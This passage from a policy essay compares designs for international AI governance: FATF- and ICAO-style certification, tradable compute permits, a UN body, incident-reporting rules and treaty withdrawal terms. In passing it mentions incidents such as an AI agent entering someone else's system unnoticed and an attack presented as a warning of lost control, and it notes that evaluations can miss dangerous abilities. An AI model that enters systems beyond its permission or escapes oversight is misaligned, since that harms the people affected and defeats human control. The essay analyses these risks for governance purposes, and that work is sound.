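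Civil aviation works partly in this way. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear control, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944. It sets minimum standards, and each government certifies its own aircraft, pilots and airlines. Other governments must accept those certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

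ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. National regulators impose the penalties. The United States, for example, bars airlines from adding routes to its airports if it finds that their home regulator falls short of ICAO standards. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, much as Trager and colleagues exclude military AI.

Trager's *Foreign Affairs* essay of December 2026 draws more on finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has no treaty. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It assesses whether a country's laws and regulators stop illegal transactions, and does not send inspectors into banks. Countries that fail go on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list, and members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries. As Trager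 explains, a bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in blacklisted countries. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

An AI body could start with a similar declaration, and Trager thinks governments could set one up within months. Its standards might prohibit models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Reviewers could read US laws and executive orders to find out whether companies must report incidents. A Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, adds that companies renting out compute would check their customers' activity for violations and report them, as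 banks do. A global register of compute could follow.

The FATF model has two advantages over a treaty. FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, while a treaty amendment can wait years for ratification. A body not founded on a treaty could also include Taiwan, which already belongs to FATF's regional affiliate under the name Chinese Taipei.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also proposes a framework for AI along FATF's lines. SCSP, an American think tank, suggests a G20 forum similar to the Financial Stability Board, which would set non-binding standards that national regulators could adopt. SCSP rules out a treaty organisation because ratification would be difficult and international institutions face scepticism.

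Countries outside Trager's scheme would lose customers and supplies. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory. The design therefore relies on concentration in the supply chain, and on members' markets being too valuable to lose. It avoids much of the opacity problem because it checks laws instead of data centres, but a country can have a good law and enforce it poorly. Trager accepts that the scheme could not detect secret state programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

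Some of the refusals would also be hard to carry out. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be as impractical as the one proposed for electronics cleaned with CFC-113. A ban on selling AI services to a listed country is more practical, but companies would have to know who their users are. The directive that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but the company could not check users' nationality in real time and shut everyone out for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

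A more basic objection is that an AI body would lack FATF's leverage. Banks obey FATF largely because they need dollars, so its threats depend on American power. An AI body would have to put pressure on the United States itself, and on China. Trager replies that both would probably join if their trading partners did, since membership would make it easier to sell their technology abroad. He would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but they would still be bound by the rules. Even if both stayed out, he argues, their companies would have to follow the standards to keep access to customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

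PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Under the plan, countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits.

The threat of losing customers is believable for products that companies sell abroad, but it does little about models that a company uses internally. According to Biometric Update, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents it describes all happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. A threat to cut off supplies is less believable. The Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking exports to China under pressure from the United States, but both depend on American military protection and would be unlikely to restrict exports to the United States. Permanent seats are another problem because, under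 a consensus rule, either power could block a finding against itself.

### Tradable permits for compute

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph takes as his model the carbon market that the European Union launched in 2005. The EU capped total emissions, issued permits and let companies trade them. At first it issued too many permits and their price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. Christoph argues that compute would be even easier to measure than carbon, because cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour.

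A regulator would decide which training runs were "high-stakes" and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. A developer would need permits for its run's compute multiplied by a risk score from independent evaluators. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and evaluators give the first a multiplier of 0.5 because it has strong safeguards, and the second 1.5. If permits cost $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP (an invented price), the first pays $50 million for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of permits and the second pays $150 million for 1.5 × 10²⁶. The second developer would save money by matching the first one's safeguards if doing so cost less than $100 million. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating.

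The multiplier resembles the Montreal Protocol's ozone-depleting potentials, but those come from chemistry and are the same for every producer. A risk score would come from tests that can miss dangerous abilities, and developers would have a large financial interest in the result. If evaluators were too lenient and gave everyone a multiplier of 0.5, developers could use twice the compute the cap was meant to allow.

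Trading permits raises a problem that carbon markets don't have. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter who buys the permits. But with every multiplier at 1, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow ten runs of 10²⁶ or one of 10²⁷, and the single run would probably produce a much more capable model than any of the ten. The developers that expected most from a giant run would bid most for permits, so trading could direct compute towards the runs that worry people. A separate ceiling on each run would prevent this.

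Christoph doesn't say whether the regulator would be national or international. He suggests that coalitions of countries could recognise each other's audits, and that money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. In an international market, states would have to agree on how to allocate the permits initially. The United States would get about 72 per cent if permits were allocated by current compute, but about 4 per cent if they were allocated by population, and it would then have to buy the rest of what it needed. Allocation by population would let poorer countries sell permits, which would give them a reason to join, as the Multilateral Fund did for ozone. But the United States, whose participation matters most, would pay for it.

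A developer could also train in a country outside the market. The EU has begun to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel, but nobody can measure how much compute went into an imported product. Permits would therefore need controls on the supply of chips to countries outside the market, so they would rely on concentration, as a cap does. Also as with a cap, a developer who needed less compute would be less restricted, because it would need fewer permits.

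The main objection is that compute does not measure harm. Christoph concedes this, and also expects developers to split their work to stay below the threshold. He answers that bank regulators face the same trade-offs when they require more capital for riskier loans, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. Banking is a mixed precedent, because before the 2007–08 financial crisis banks bought large amounts of mortgage securities that the rules treated as safe and that later collapsed. That error was expensive, but governments could repair it. They may not be able to do the same after the weights of a dangerous model leak.

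### An institution under the United Nations

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, it calls for companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

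Twenty-two leaders had signed the statement at its launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. More than 30 countries had backed it by November, according to [Re]Group Playbook. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

The UN already has two bodies that such an institution could build on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assembles evidence, and has called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all countries together to discuss AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the Dialogue's second session will be in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on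 AI for 15 December 2026 to prepare for it. The panel does for AI some of what the Scientific Assessment Panel does for ozone, but the Dialogue has no limits to tighten in response to the panel's findings.

At the General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention on AI, Singapore a framework convention, Britain a set of global principles and Austria an instrument on autonomous weapons. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation says that developed and developing countries disagree about what makes AI dangerous. She traces the UN's work on AI to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons. Thirteen years later there is still no treaty on these weapons, and there was a recent setback in negotiating one.

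This design needs concentration least of all, because its strength is universal membership. That would help with diffusion, since countries that gained dangerous abilities later would already be members. Opacity is the main threat, because a rule that governments meet when a model crosses a threshold requires a test whose result they all accept, and METR's time horizons are not reliable enough for that. The company that trained the model would also have to report the result in time. Governments would then have to meet, agree and act in the few months before open-weight models caught up.

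Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that one global agency is unlikely to handle AI well because the problems it raises differ so much between fields. He would update existing institutions instead. The leaders' statement is partly in line with this view, since it calls on states to build on what exists while they explore something new. American opposition is harder to answer. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. According to Brookings, China wants to build an alternative set of institutions.

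Supporters of a UN body for AI can cite the IAEA, which began in 1957 with both superpowers as members and few powers over either. It took on its main inspection job only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A weak institution can therefore become useful once states agree on something for it to enforce. But the United States proposed the IAEA and opposes an AI equivalent.

### Rules on conduct

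The least demanding agreements would regulate conduct rather than capabilities, for example by requiring states or companies to report serious incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In its account, the regimes for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started with narrow measures to reduce risk and later expanded.

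Any country could join a reporting agreement, because it would give up no technology. In the game with ten countries, a duty would need no trade ban if its burden on a country were smaller than the benefit of 1 the country gets from its own restraint. States outside the agreement would lose only the information that members share. The Paris call and the channel between Washington and Beijing are already steps toward such an agreement, although neither specifies what a party must report.

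Aviation shows how to make reporting less painful. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an airliner crashes investigates, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the plane may take part. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Airlines accept this partly because a crash is hard to hide, but an AI company may not notice that its agent has entered someone else's system, as the Medicare case showed. Reporting therefore relies on someone detecting the incident, so opacity would make it fail. Diffusion would also weaken it, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private machines will not report incidents.

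The legal scholar Federico Fusco argues, as Biometric Update recounts, that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. He would add a duty to notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risk and restrict access when a model has serious cyber abilities and exposure is foreseeable. This is a serious objection to agreements that only require incident reports. Defenders of those agreements can answer that the 2026 incidents happened during testing, so a reporting duty that covers internal tests could produce warnings before release. Such a duty would work only for companies that look for problems and report them.

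Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that governance below the level of the state, such as voluntary norms among companies, is insufficient when someone gains more from a harmful act than they lose through others' disapproval.

### How a state could leave

Most treaties let a party withdraw, and the right terms depend on what the agreement is for. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes withdrawal, when one state leaves although the agreement has not achieved its aim, from relaxation, when the parties raise the limit because they have met agreed conditions. The earlier treaties he examined mainly set out how a single state can leave, and none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends.

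Unlike a permanent ban, a cap meant to last only until AI is safe needs terms for relaxing it, and each simple option has a flaw. If the cap expires on a fixed date, developers can spend the last years preparing for a rush. If it ends after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep it can cause an incident. A council of experts could decide when to relax it, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council and refuse to be bound.

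Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on ozone postponed limits while scientists worked. Because AI changes much faster, Finke would impose the limit first and decide later when to lift it.

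Finke's withdrawal terms are meant to protect members from outsiders. A party could leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. This notice period is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. Under the law of treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw.

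North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some parties still do not accept that it has left. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed no exit for about 14 years. Finke regards it as relatively successful, although some parties violated it and Japan gave notice that ended it at the earliest date the treaty allowed.

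A short notice period also helps a member that wants to break away. It could prepare during the four months and then complete a 100-day training run, so the other parties would have about seven months between the announcement and the finished model. No party has used the Montreal Protocol's withdrawal clause, and a country that did would do little extra damage to the ozone layer during its year's notice. For a cap on AI, a longer notice period would protect members from each other but leave them more exposed to outsiders. The better choice depends on which threat is greater, and while the United States and China hold most of the compute, the greater threat comes from them.

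The other designs need different terms. A country that left a certification scheme would lose its certificate and its market access, so the scheme could allow withdrawal at short notice. A country in a permit market might sell its permits and then withdraw to train without any, so withdrawal should take effect only when the permits expire. Leaving a reporting agreement brings little advantage, so the usual year's notice would be enough, provided the country still had to report earlier incidents. Finke thinks that limits defined by capability, which the proposed UN institution would need, might not require relaxation terms because they would target the danger directly. He adds that nobody yet knows how to define such limits so that developers could not game them.

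The table sets the designs against the three properties and the interests of states.

| Design | Opacity | Diffusion | Concentration | State interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Needs inspectors in data centres and a way to find hidden chips | Main threat, as cheaper training slips under the cap | Relies on few chipmakers and few frontier developers | Weak for the United States and China, which give up most |
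| Certification of countries | Checks laws, so it needs less access, but misses secret and military projects | Can update its standards quickly, but cannot recall published weights | Relies on the chip supply chain and on members' large markets | Strong for countries that sell to members, uncertain for the two leaders |
| Tradable permits | Compute is countable, but risk scores depend on unreliable tests | Cheaper training needs fewer permits | Relies on few chip and cloud suppliers | Strong for countries with permits to sell, weak for those that must buy |
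| UN institution with capability thresholds | Main threat, as the thresholds need tests that all governments accept | Wide membership helps, but governments may have only months to act | Does not need it, but can do little while the leaders stay out | Strong for many middle powers, opposed by the United States |
| Rules on conduct | Main threat, as nobody can report an incident they have not noticed | Users of open-weight models will not report | Helps, since a few developers would make most of the reports | Strongest overall, because the duties cost little |
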